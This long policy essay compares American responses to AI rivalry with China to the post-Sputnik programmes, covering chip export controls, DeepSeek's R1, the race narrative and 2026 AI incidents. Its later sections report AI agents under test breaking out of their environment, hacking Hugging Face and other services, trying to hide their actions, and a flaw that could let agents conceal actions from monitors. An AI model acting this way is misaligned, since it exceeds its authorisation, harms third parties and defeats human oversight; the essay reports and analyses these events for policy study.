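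In July 2019 Politico asked whether "another Sputnik moment" was near. It quoted an analyst, Elsa Kania, who compared the $16 billion that the city of Tianjin planned to spend on AI with the several billion that the US government was investing. A writer for The Intercept attacked the article the same week, objecting that Sputnik had not surprised Washington, that the chief innovation of the period was an arsenal of nuclear missiles, and that nobody had explained what beating China at AI would mean. Kania's comparison also matched unlike things, as the count of Soviet engineers had, because the Tianjin figure was a city's announced ambition and not a yearly budget. That December, Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold of Georgetown University estimated that China's public spending on AI research had come to a few billion dollars in 2018, roughly the scale of American plans.

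Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as its chairman. In March 2021 the commissioners reported that the United States was not prepared and that China's progress "should concern all Americans". They wanted the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI, and tighter export controls on chipmaking machines. They proposed doubling federal money for non-military AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. They also asked for a second National Defense Education Act, with thousands of new fellowships.

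Some of their requests were meant to reduce risk. They wanted the United States to declare that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China. President Biden and Xi Jinping, China's leader, agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of that decision.

Congress gave the most support to the chip industry. In the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, it committed $52 billion to making chips at home, according to Financial Express' *The battle for AI hegemony*. Congress did not pass the second education act. In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

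Those restrictions came partly from people who thought AI was dangerous. Paul Triolo writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that in 2021 and 2022 policymakers were looking for ways to stop anyone from misusing advanced AI. Their worry then narrowed to China, which might misuse the technology or be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches capable people at most intellectual work. Jason Matheny, one of the people behind the controls, had studied threats to human survival at Oxford and then worked for Schmidt's commission.

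The controls are hard to classify by the test used for the programmes of 1957, because China was already behind. They were competitive in the ordinary sense, since their main purpose was to keep China behind. But officials also wanted to keep the chips away from Chinese weapons designers, and they would have had reason to do that whichever country led in AI.

### Two surges after ChatGPT

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within ten weeks the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI systems, were competing openly. Microsoft increased its investment in OpenAI, eventually to $13 billion. On 6 February 2023 Google announced a rival chatbot. The next day Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, presented a search engine that used OpenAI's technology and said "the race starts today". In September Amazon promised up to $4 billion to Anthropic, a company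 founded by former OpenAI researchers.

The companies in this contest were competing with one another rather than with China. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a few companies and the other between two superpowers. In 2023, the corporate race was much easier to see than the one between the superpowers.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asked developers in an open letter to stop training their largest systems for six months. None of the leading companies did. In May hundreds of researchers, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

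Governments acted that autumn. On 30 October Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results. On 1 and 2 November the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in declaring that the most capable models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. Britain turned a £100 million taskforce into the first AI Safety Institute. The United States announced an institute within the federal standards agency, and Congress later allowed it up to $10 million for its first year.

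The institutes test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. A model that can help a terrorist is dangerous whichever country built it, so this testing counts as risk reduction. It also started sooner than similar work in the 1950s. The first institutes opened eleven months after ChatGPT's release, while ARPA was not assigned to detect nuclear tests until almost two years after Sputnik. The companies moved faster because each could decide on its own to release a chatbot.

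Some critics thought the governments were focusing on the wrong dangers. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* criticizes officials for convening taskforces on hypothetical systems while automated surveillance and weapons were already harming people.

Rivalry with China also entered the safety debate. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyzes Congress's hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. It reports that speakers often assumed American companies were doing necessary work by building AI that carried American values, and that one speaker cautioned against "the Chinese model approach" to regulation.

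ChatGPT strengthened the case inside the White House for slowing China down. Transformer reports that three ideas became popular among policymakers: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would gain a lasting advantage. In January 2025 Axios wrote that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials "came back to China". The alarm of 2023 led to funding for the first safety institutes, but it also gave officials a stronger reason to race.

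### DeepSeek's R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. Reasoning models write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI had shown the first well-known one, o1, four months earlier but kept its training method secret.

DeepSeek's engineers gave their model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. The model tried each problem many times, and the engineers adjusted it to make the kinds of attempts that succeeded more likely. With practice, it wrote longer solutions and went back to correct its own mistakes. R1 scored 79.8 percent on a difficult American school mathematics competition, against 79.2 percent for o1. DeepSeek published a description of the method and the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough hardware could run R1.

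The reported cost of training caused more alarm than the test scores. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run for V3, the model on which it built R1, cost about $5.6 million. That figure excluded salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of chips, but many people took it for the cost of the whole project. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any American company up to then.

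The investor Marc Andreessen had written the day before that R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment". David Wade, a former chief of staff at the State Department, had already applied the phrase to an earlier DeepSeek reasoning model in late 2024, in *American AI has reached its Sputnik moment*, published in The Hill. A commentary in Project Syndicate called for a mobilisation on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, though it also said that a strong Chinese model should have surprised nobody.

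The comparison between DeepSeek's R1 and Sputnik was sound in one way, because both showed the public that a rival was closer than they had thought, though specialists already had good reason to expect it. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 found that R1 matched the leading American model on some evaluations in February 2025, according to Zee News' *AI की अगली महाशक्ति कौन?*

But in 1957 the Soviets did something no American rocket had done, while DeepSeek caught up with a model OpenAI had already shown. DeepSeek also trained its models on Nvidia's chips. The Soviet Union kept its rocket's design secret, whereas American companies could read DeepSeek's method and use it.

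R1 was also poor evidence of how much China could build. IT Brief UK reported that DeepSeek's chief executive had said money had "never been the problem", but bans on advanced chips were. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the American lead in compute, the total processing power of the chips available for AI, at about ten to one. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* treats that lead as decisive in the long run. Judging China's capacity from one excellent model risked repeating the mistake Americans made when they inferred a large Soviet missile force from a few flights of the R-7.

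R1 did not cause the first American measures that followed its release either. The order of events in January 2025 rules that out.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1. Donald Trump takes office and revokes Biden's order on AI safety. |
| 21 January | Trump announces Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to invest $500 billion in data centres. |
| 23 January | Trump orders officials to change policies that might hold back AI development. |
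| 26 January | Andreessen calls R1 a Sputnik moment. |
| 27 January | Nvidia's shares fall. |

Private investors, not Congress, promised the money for Stargate. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) cites the project as an example of how claims about AGI and the race with China can justify enormous building programmes. After the panic over the Chinese model R1, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the model showed that the president had been right to revoke Biden's order, which Trump had done before the panic.

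### From the Paris summit to the Genesis Mission

In Paris in February 2025, the French government held a successor to the Bletchley summit and called it the AI Action Summit, leaving out the word "safety". Vice-President JD Vance warned there that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" (Abiri, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 2025). China signed the summit's final statement, but the United States and Britain did not.

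Three days later Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on weapons, cyber-attacks and crime instead of bias or free speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department also gave it competitive work, which included assessing foreign AI systems and resisting foreign rules that might burden American companies. Both institutes continued testing whether models could help with cyber-attacks and biological weapons.

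The White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025. The drafters began by declaring that the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real*. Most of their proposals were meant to speed up American AI, including fewer rules, faster construction of data centres and more government purchases of AI. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) lists two others, support for models with published weights and exports of complete American systems to allies. But the drafters also asked for research on how models work and how to control them, government tests of national-security risks, and better screening of synthetic DNA orders. The government would have had reason to pay for that work even if China had been far behind.

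On 24 November 2025 Trump ordered the Department of Energy to begin the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project. It was to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in a single platform for AI research. Officials had 270 days to show that the platform could work on at least one scientific problem. The order provided no new money, because only Congress can appropriate it. ARPA, by contrast, had received $520 million from Congress for its first full fiscal year. Trump described a race for technological dominance, but research on energy, materials and medicine would be useful regardless of China's progress, which made the mission more like the education act of 1958 than like Apollo.

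Appeals to a race with China did not always succeed in Congress. In May 2025 the House voted for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the head of an industry group called "important in the race against China". On 1 July the Senate struck it out by 99 votes to 1.

### Who promoted the race narrative

The race narrative is the claim that the United States and China are racing for decisive AI superiority and that the United States must win. *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, examines who has promoted it. Lu's article in Transformer sets out much of their evidence.

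They trace the narrative to 2017, when the Chinese plan appeared, and find that companies soon used it to resist regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that said a California bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times in its advice on the Action Plan, using the rivalry to support its requests on data centres, government purchases and copyright.

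Other companies wanted contracts. Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale received a Defense Department deal worth $249 million in 2022. The chief executive of the software company Palantir gave similar warnings, and his company won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The earliest such warning came from Sam Altman of OpenAI, who told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

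Beating China was as flexible a goal as catching up with the Soviets had been in 1957, and companies that shared it disagreed about how to achieve it. Anthropic wanted to deny China advanced chips, as Biden had tried to do. Nvidia wanted to sell the chips, and Sacks agreed because he thought victory meant a world running on American technology. In May 2025 the Commerce Department said it would withdraw Biden's worldwide limits on chip exports, and in December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China.

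The study is good evidence of who benefited from the narrative but weaker evidence of what they believed, and Lu accepts that some were sincere. A company can also profit from a true claim. Transformer has connections to the dispute, which Lu discloses. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, once gave OpenAI $30 million, has close links with Anthropic, and supported research centres that influenced Biden's chip controls. But the article describes that influence and criticises people on both sides of the export dispute, so it does not read as a defence of the funder.

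### Whether China is trying to reach AGI first

Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further than the joint study. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he calls the race between the two countries largely a fiction and says the real race to AGI is among companies based mostly in the United States.

China's published policies give him some support. Its most complete national strategy, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through industry and public services and does not mention AGI. The government promised only to "explore development paths" for general AI in its five-year plan of March 2026. The Chinese term for AGI also means "general-purpose" AI, which suggests a widely useful tool more than a decisive weapon. The state also has not gathered the country's chips in one place, which a serious national attempt to build AGI would probably require.

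Chinese companies have also spent much less. Private investment in AI in 2025 came to $286 billion in the United States, 23 times the Chinese figure, according to the Financial Express. That comparison leaves out Chinese government funds, which put roughly $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Heather West of the consultancy Eurasia Group, interviewed by Kliment in *What is the “AI race” anyway?*, thinks the two countries have different goals. She puts Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones but says China is winning the contest for worldwide use.

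Some evidence suggests that China may be racing to build AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and the AI company Zhipu have all said they want to build it. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan in financing for the AI industry, and Chinese authorities have advised leading AI specialists to avoid travelling to the United States. A government would also not describe a secret AGI programme in a published strategy. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, say only that China does not seem to be racing "at any rate in public".

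It is hard to tell whether China has chosen a goal other than AGI or lacks the means to pursue it. David Feith, who favours strict chip controls, cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have complained about the chip shortage. If the shortage is the obstacle, Chinese companies might spend far more on AGI once they could buy more chips. If the government prefers practical uses, the companies would mostly use the extra chips to run more of their existing services. The sale of H200 chips to China may help show which explanation is right, though companies and the government may want different things.

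Current evidence suggests that China wants to be a leading AI power, but shows little sign of a national race to AGI. That could change, as it did with Soviet ICBMs after 1961. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, a Chinese participant said that the opening line of the American Action Plan had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

### The case for racing

People who want the United States to race have different fears. In a 2023 essay against AI regulation, Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". He expected the Chinese government to use AI to control its own people and to spread that system abroad. He did not think AI itself would turn against humanity, so he believed going faster would not make the country less safe.

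Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, did think that AI might escape human control, and he drew the same conclusion. In *Situational Awareness*, a long essay published in June 2024, he predicted that AI systems would soon do AI research themselves. Progress would then become so fast that a lead of months could decide a war, and a dictatorship that won could make its rule permanent. He expected the Chinese Communist Party to realise this and make an all-out effort. He wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion dollars' worth of data centres and power plants.

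Aschenbrenner argued that a healthy lead would help with the danger of losing control because it "gives us room to maneuver". A developer well ahead of its rivals could stop for some months to make its systems safe, which one level with them would be afraid to do. He thought the United States could then use its strength to negotiate international safety rules. He later started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and now manages more than $1.5 billion. He stands to gain if people believe him, though the fund is also a bet on his own prediction.

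Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in an October 2024 essay that a coalition of democracies develop AI quickly and keep advanced chips from its rivals. The coalition would then offer other countries a share of the economic benefits if they stopped competing with the democracies and moved towards democratic government. Countries that refused would face a coalition with a much stronger, AI-equipped military. Amodei thought powerful AI would not favour democracy by itself, so democratic governments had to secure the advantage.

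In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, with long-term contracts for leading AI companies and priority access to supplies.

Those who favour racing also doubt that China would keep an agreement to slow down. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that China has often enjoyed the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding their obligations. That is a reason to insist on verification, though governments would find it harder to verify limits on AI software than to count missile silos from orbit.

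Rendall and colleagues direct their main objections at Aschenbrenner. He assumes that the United States could approach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, without provoking a Chinese attack. The United States would then have to persuade or disarm a nuclear power without unacceptable losses. An American monopoly could also help someone become a dictator at home, and a country would gain nothing by winning the race if it could not control its system.

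Much depends on how long a lead would last. Abiri points out that the measured gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. If leads disappear that quickly, a developer has no time to pause. Feith could reply that test scores don't measure the much larger American lead in chips, which could let the United States widen the gap again. But if he is right about the chips, that lead also weakens the case against regulation, because a country with ten times its rival's computing power can spare some of it for safety tests.

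Aschenbrenner's argument also requires a government willing to use its lead to slow down. Early in 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, told the military to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means that an AI system pursues the goals people intend. The Action Plan and the Genesis order did not specify how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down.

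## The AI incidents of 2026 and what they led to

In July 2026, AI systems that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Sputnik, AlphaGo and DeepSeek's R1 had alarmed people because a rival had done something impressive. This time the alarm came from an American developer's failure to control its own systems, and there was no foreign lead to catch up with. If a country's response depends on what caused the alarm, the responses of 2026 should have leaned more towards reducing risk than those of 1957.

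### What the systems did

The systems were agents, AI programs that use software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. One ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had recently released, and another on an unreleased model, according to the Russian magazine Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. OpenAI was testing how well they could carry out cyber-attacks and had deliberately made some tasks impossible. The agents got out of the test environment and looked for data that might help them. They gained access to a limited set of Hugging Face's data and several accounts.

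VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents broke into Hugging Face and tried to hide what they had done. They also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

Anthropic had this problem too. It said that its Claude models had hacked three companies, and Britain's AI Security Institute found 19 instances in which Anthropic's Mythos or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. In September another OpenAI research model gained limited internet access. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security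 overhaul* (2026).

That figure gives some idea of how widely the agents acted without authorisation, but little idea of the damage, because such actions can be trivial or serious. Much of the evidence also comes from the companies that built the systems. They have reason to play down their mistakes, but admitting them can also advertise how capable a model is. Constellation Research asked whether Anthropic's disclosure was real worry or marketing. Evidence of the main incident doesn't depend on OpenAI's word, because Hugging Face reported the attack before OpenAI accepted responsibility.

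Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to defend itself against agents built by an American company, so the breach did not fit well with the narrative of an AI race between the United States and China.

The table lists the main responses in order and, as with the 1950s programmes, classifies them by whether the work would have been worth doing even if the rival were behind.

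| Date in 2026 | Response | Result of the test | Kind of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July | OpenAI shuts down a service it used for training | Risk reduction | Company decision |
| By mid-August | More than 100 organisations join an alliance on AI security | Risk reduction | Promise |
| By 18 August | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and extends its monitoring | Risk reduction | Company decision, paid for by OpenAI |
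| September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models for 11 days | Risk reduction | Company decision, paid for by OpenAI |
| Late September | The United States and China agree to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents | Risk reduction | Promise between governments |
| 29 September | AI companies sign a White House accord | Mostly risk reduction | Voluntary promise |
| 4 October | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | Mixed | Order to report within 120 days |
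| 3 November | Voters restrict data centres in local ballots | Mostly neither | Binding local rules |

### How OpenAI slowed its own work

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI discovered on 20 July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company shut down the service that ran some of its training tasks and stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon allowed a more limited form of this work, then checked the remaining tasks one by one before letting them resume.

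OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, set out longer-term changes. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold at publication. Besides the breach, OpenAI gave as a reason for caution that its unreleased model Astra might be able to carry out cyber-attacks at the level the company classed as critical.

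Before July, OpenAI had mainly monitored the work it considered most dangerous, and had not covered every run in which models used tools. It now put detectors on the internal activity of its most capable models during training and testing with tools. Suspicious cases went to more powerful automated investigators, which examined everything the model had done. OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes, and expected them to pause the work if they could not establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alarm was false. Monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as running the models it covered.

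The pause and the monitoring would have been worthwhile whichever company or country led in AI, so they count as risk reduction. OpenAI reported that they delayed its most advanced research, while its competitors could continue theirs. Outside experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the hack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

But the pause was short and partial. OpenAI said it "did not halt all research", and *Pacing our model development* explained that the company was slowing some of its most advanced training to speed up work on safeguards. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to prevent another breach, since few customers want to buy from a company whose agents attack other businesses. The test doesn't require unselfish motives, because a submarine that could survive a surprise attack made war less likely even if the Navy wanted it for the sake of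 its budget.

The September incident led to the second pause. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after it had stopped, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, the company had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and some reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents found and reported one in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites depend on, so that repair protected people who had nothing to do with OpenAI.

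On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI safety, reported further weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the groups that it had patched every flaw affecting the safeguards in use, but The Straits Times reported that the groups had not verified the repairs. The public therefore had to rely largely on OpenAI's word that 11 days had been long enough.

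OpenAI had promised to slow or stop whenever continuing would pose an "unacceptable safety risk". It showed in the summer that it would act on the promise, which is better evidence than the wording. However, the company decides for itself which risks are unacceptable. It also expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If so, safety work will increasingly require models that are good at cyber-attacks, and it will be harder to distinguish that work from the capabilities it is meant to control. ARPA faced a similar problem in the 1960s, when its research on stopping Soviet warheads also taught it how to get American ones through.

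### What the companies offered and what the White House accepted

Some of the proposals discussed after the breach predated it. The heads of three leading developers each published a plan for governing AI in June and July, according to *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (Görgen, 2026), an opinion article that appeared the day after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the hack.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic based his proposal on aircraft regulation. Outside testers would have to check every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for the dangers of cyber-attacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and the automation of AI research. The government could block a model's release and fine a company in proportion to its revenue. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred an industry-funded body. Developers would send it new models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily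 at first and later as a requirement. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted a US-led international forum that would set standards and give access to the technology only to countries that accepted them.

Amodei's plan is clearly meant to reduce risk, since a model that can help someone make a biological weapon needs testing no matter who built it. Altman's plan is also competitive, because it would let the United States decide who gets the technology. Görgen objects that in all three plans the companies were designing their own regulators. He makes a related complaint about "We Must Act Now", a four-sentence statement of 13 July signed by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including executives from the leading developers. The statement called on governments and industry to build safeguards but assigned no task to anyone in particular.

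After the breach, more than 100 organisations joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia had proposed. Members such as Microsoft, Samsung and the Linux Foundation plan to write shared security standards for AI agents. These standards would be useful whoever was ahead in AI, but so far the members have only announced plans.

On 29 September Trump met the heads of AI companies at the White House and announced that they had signed an accord. Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton* describes it as voluntary and says the companies would in effect police themselves. The Associated Press reported that the accord covered internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. An honest auditor would reduce risk at any company, whatever China was doing. But breaking the accord would not be illegal, and the government gained no power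 to stop a release. Amodei had offered the government much more than this in the summer.

The binding federal measures that Görgen describes came before the breach. He writes that Trump used an executive order in June to take an advanced model off the world market. Under the same order, the Treasury set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle with the Defense Department and the federal cybersecurity agency. It uses advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to find weaknesses in the software behind essential services so that the owners can fix them. In August, officials were also due to start reviewing new models before developers released them to trusted partners. Görgen quotes an analyst who called the result an involuntary licensing system.

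If Görgen is right, the government was already prepared to control releases when it thought a model dangerous enough. But he is a critic of the arrangement, and he points out that Congress had voted on none of it. A president can quickly withdraw an executive order, as Trump did with Biden's.

### Talks with China

Before the Hugging Face breach, the two governments had also agreed to talk. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May and decided to start a dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Officials were worried at the time about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had kept from public release so that hackers could not exploit it. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said that the two countries would work to keep such models away from "non-state actors". Both governments could want that without trusting each other, because criminals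 and terrorists threaten both.

The United States and China were still competing in other ways. The White House had recently accused Chinese organisations of stealing American technology on an industrial scale, and China had stopped Meta from buying an AI agent company with Chinese founders.

Xi came to Washington in late September. The two governments confirmed the dialogue, scheduled talks for November and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The channel was the newer part of the agreement and the more direct response to the summer's events. Bessent now named uncontrollable agents as a possible topic, along with the spread of cyber and biological weapons, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

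Paul Triolo, who advises companies on China and technology, told VOA that the channel would probably be used when an agent gained unauthorised access to computers in either country. OpenAI's agents had gained such access at Hugging Face. Without a warning, a government might mistake a runaway American or Chinese agent for a deliberate attack by the other side, just as it might mistake a false alarm about missiles for a real attack. The channel would help governments avoid that mistake whichever country had the better AI.

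The agreement left most of the practical work undone. Triolo said each country would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyber-attack that shuts down a hospital. With a threshold that high, neither government would have had to report a breach like the one at Hugging Face.

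Diplomats faced a similar problem in 1958, when they could not negotiate a nuclear test ban until scientists had worked out how to detect an explosion. Seismographs can record a foreign bomb test from thousands of miles away, but no comparable instrument exists for AI agents, so each government would depend on the other's honesty and on what companies had told it.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit might already have achieved close to as much as the relationship would allow. He said cooperation is harder because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. China also has different plans for governing AI. In July it founded the World AI Cooperation Organization with 28 other countries, and it wants the United Nations to have the central role.

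### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force on AI under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He called it the Super Intelligence Force because he wanted "super intelligence" to replace "artificial intelligence". Five days earlier he had ordered federal agencies to make the change in their documents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). The order is binding but covers only terminology.

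Trump charged the force with making sure that the United States "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and with protecting the interests of Americans. The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should do about them. It is also expected to review how companies report breaches and how officials could respond better under their existing powers. A good system for reporting incidents would reduce risk at home, and the channel with China could not work without one.

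Clayton himself emphasized keeping the lead. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* The administration had also said that too much regulation could weaken the country against China. Alarm about American systems had therefore produced a body whose first stated task was to stay ahead of a rival that had nothing to do with the breach. In December Frances Townsend argued for staying ahead in an article that RealClearPolitics republished as *White House's New SI Force Should Be Used To Win* (2026).

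The choice of members also shaped the advice Trump was likely to hear. Eisenhower brought scientists into the White House after Sputnik, and some of them became his best source of advice on a test ban. Clayton is a lawyer who previously regulated the stock market and worked as a federal prosecutor. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) and Republic World identify other members who run consumer protection, military technology and the federal workforce. They know how the government works, and Trump asked them to consult AI companies, consumers, religious groups and others. But unless they recruit specialists, they will depend heavily on the companies for technical judgements.

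The 120 days run until about 1 February 2027, so it is too early to judge the force by its recommendations. Four months may still be slow for this subject. In November, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that some experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027.

### Where public money went

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He said it was hard to recruit testers who could earn far more in private companies.

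Jay Obernolte, a Republican on the committee, had sponsored a bill to make the centre permanent with $20 million a year. The committee had approved it unanimously in June, before the breach. Obernolte thought the centre would eventually need about $100 million and had proposed that amount in an amendment, but he withdrew it because nobody knew exactly what the work would cost. At the July hearing he said the attack on Hugging Face showed how urgent the centre's mission was.

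The bill would double the centre's funding, and both parties supported it, so paying for risk reduction had little open opposition. The amounts were still very small. The computing OpenAI used to investigate one hack was estimated to have cost between just under half and one and a half times the centre's annual budget.

The government was putting much more money into the use of AI for science. On the day of the hearing, it pledged $5 billion for this (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). That is 500 times what the testing centre received for the year, although a pledge is not an appropriation and may cover a longer period. In August, the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $100 million programme to give researchers and students access to computing for AI.

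Neither programme was a response to the breach. The effort began with the Genesis Mission in 2025, and the Energy Department offered researchers $293 million for it in March. *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) reports that Darío Gil, who leads the mission, defended it as a way to keep ahead of China. The research may well lead to better medicines and materials, but these would not make AI agents easier to control.

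The government expanded science as a whole after Sputnik, but the administration asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation from $8.8 billion to $4 billion in fiscal 2027. Asad Ramzanali, a science official under Biden, pointed out that the foundation had paid for decades of the research behind today's AI.

Congress had little time between July and December to pass a new budget, so the small sums for safety are weak evidence that it had rejected the idea of funding it. ARPA also didn't get the job of detecting nuclear tests until almost two years after Sputnik, though Congress gave it half a billion dollars for other work in the first year. The testing centre received no comparable sum in 2026 after the breach, even with support from the White House and both parties.

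### What people told pollsters

Politicians and editors were more alarmed than the public in 1957, whereas many people had been worried about AI for some time before the 2026 breach. The first two polls in the table come from Gold (2025), *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, the third from Weigel (2025), *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, and the last from NDTV Profit, *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

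| Date | Pollster | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Gallup | 80% of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly |
| November 2025 | Pew Research Center | Nearly equal shares of Republicans and Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life |
| November 2025 | Edelman | 32% of Americans were confident about AI, and 17% wanted to see greater use of it in everyday life |
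| 3 November 2026 | NBC exit poll | Two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good |

Gallup's result is the most relevant to slowing AI down, but it dates from ten months before the breach. Its question also combined AI safety with data security, so some people may have been thinking about their privacy rather than systems that escape control. The NBC poll asked people who had just voted about harm of every kind. Because the questions and the people differed, the polls cannot show how much concern rose in 2026 or how much of any rise the breach caused.

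NDTV Profit says that concern grew during the year because of AI-enabled hacks and a backlash against data centres. That is plausible, but the two causes may lead voters to want different things. A voter who fears runaway agents may want more testing, while one who is angry about an electricity bill may be satisfied if the company builds its data centre elsewhere.

### What the November elections changed

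Two networks of political groups, both with money from the AI industry, spent heavily on the elections. Public First, whose backers include Anthropic and Amodei, wanted stricter rules and spent more than $63 million. Leading the Future, whose backers include Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted lighter federal rules and spent at least $54 million. Each spent more than five times the federal testing centre's annual budget.

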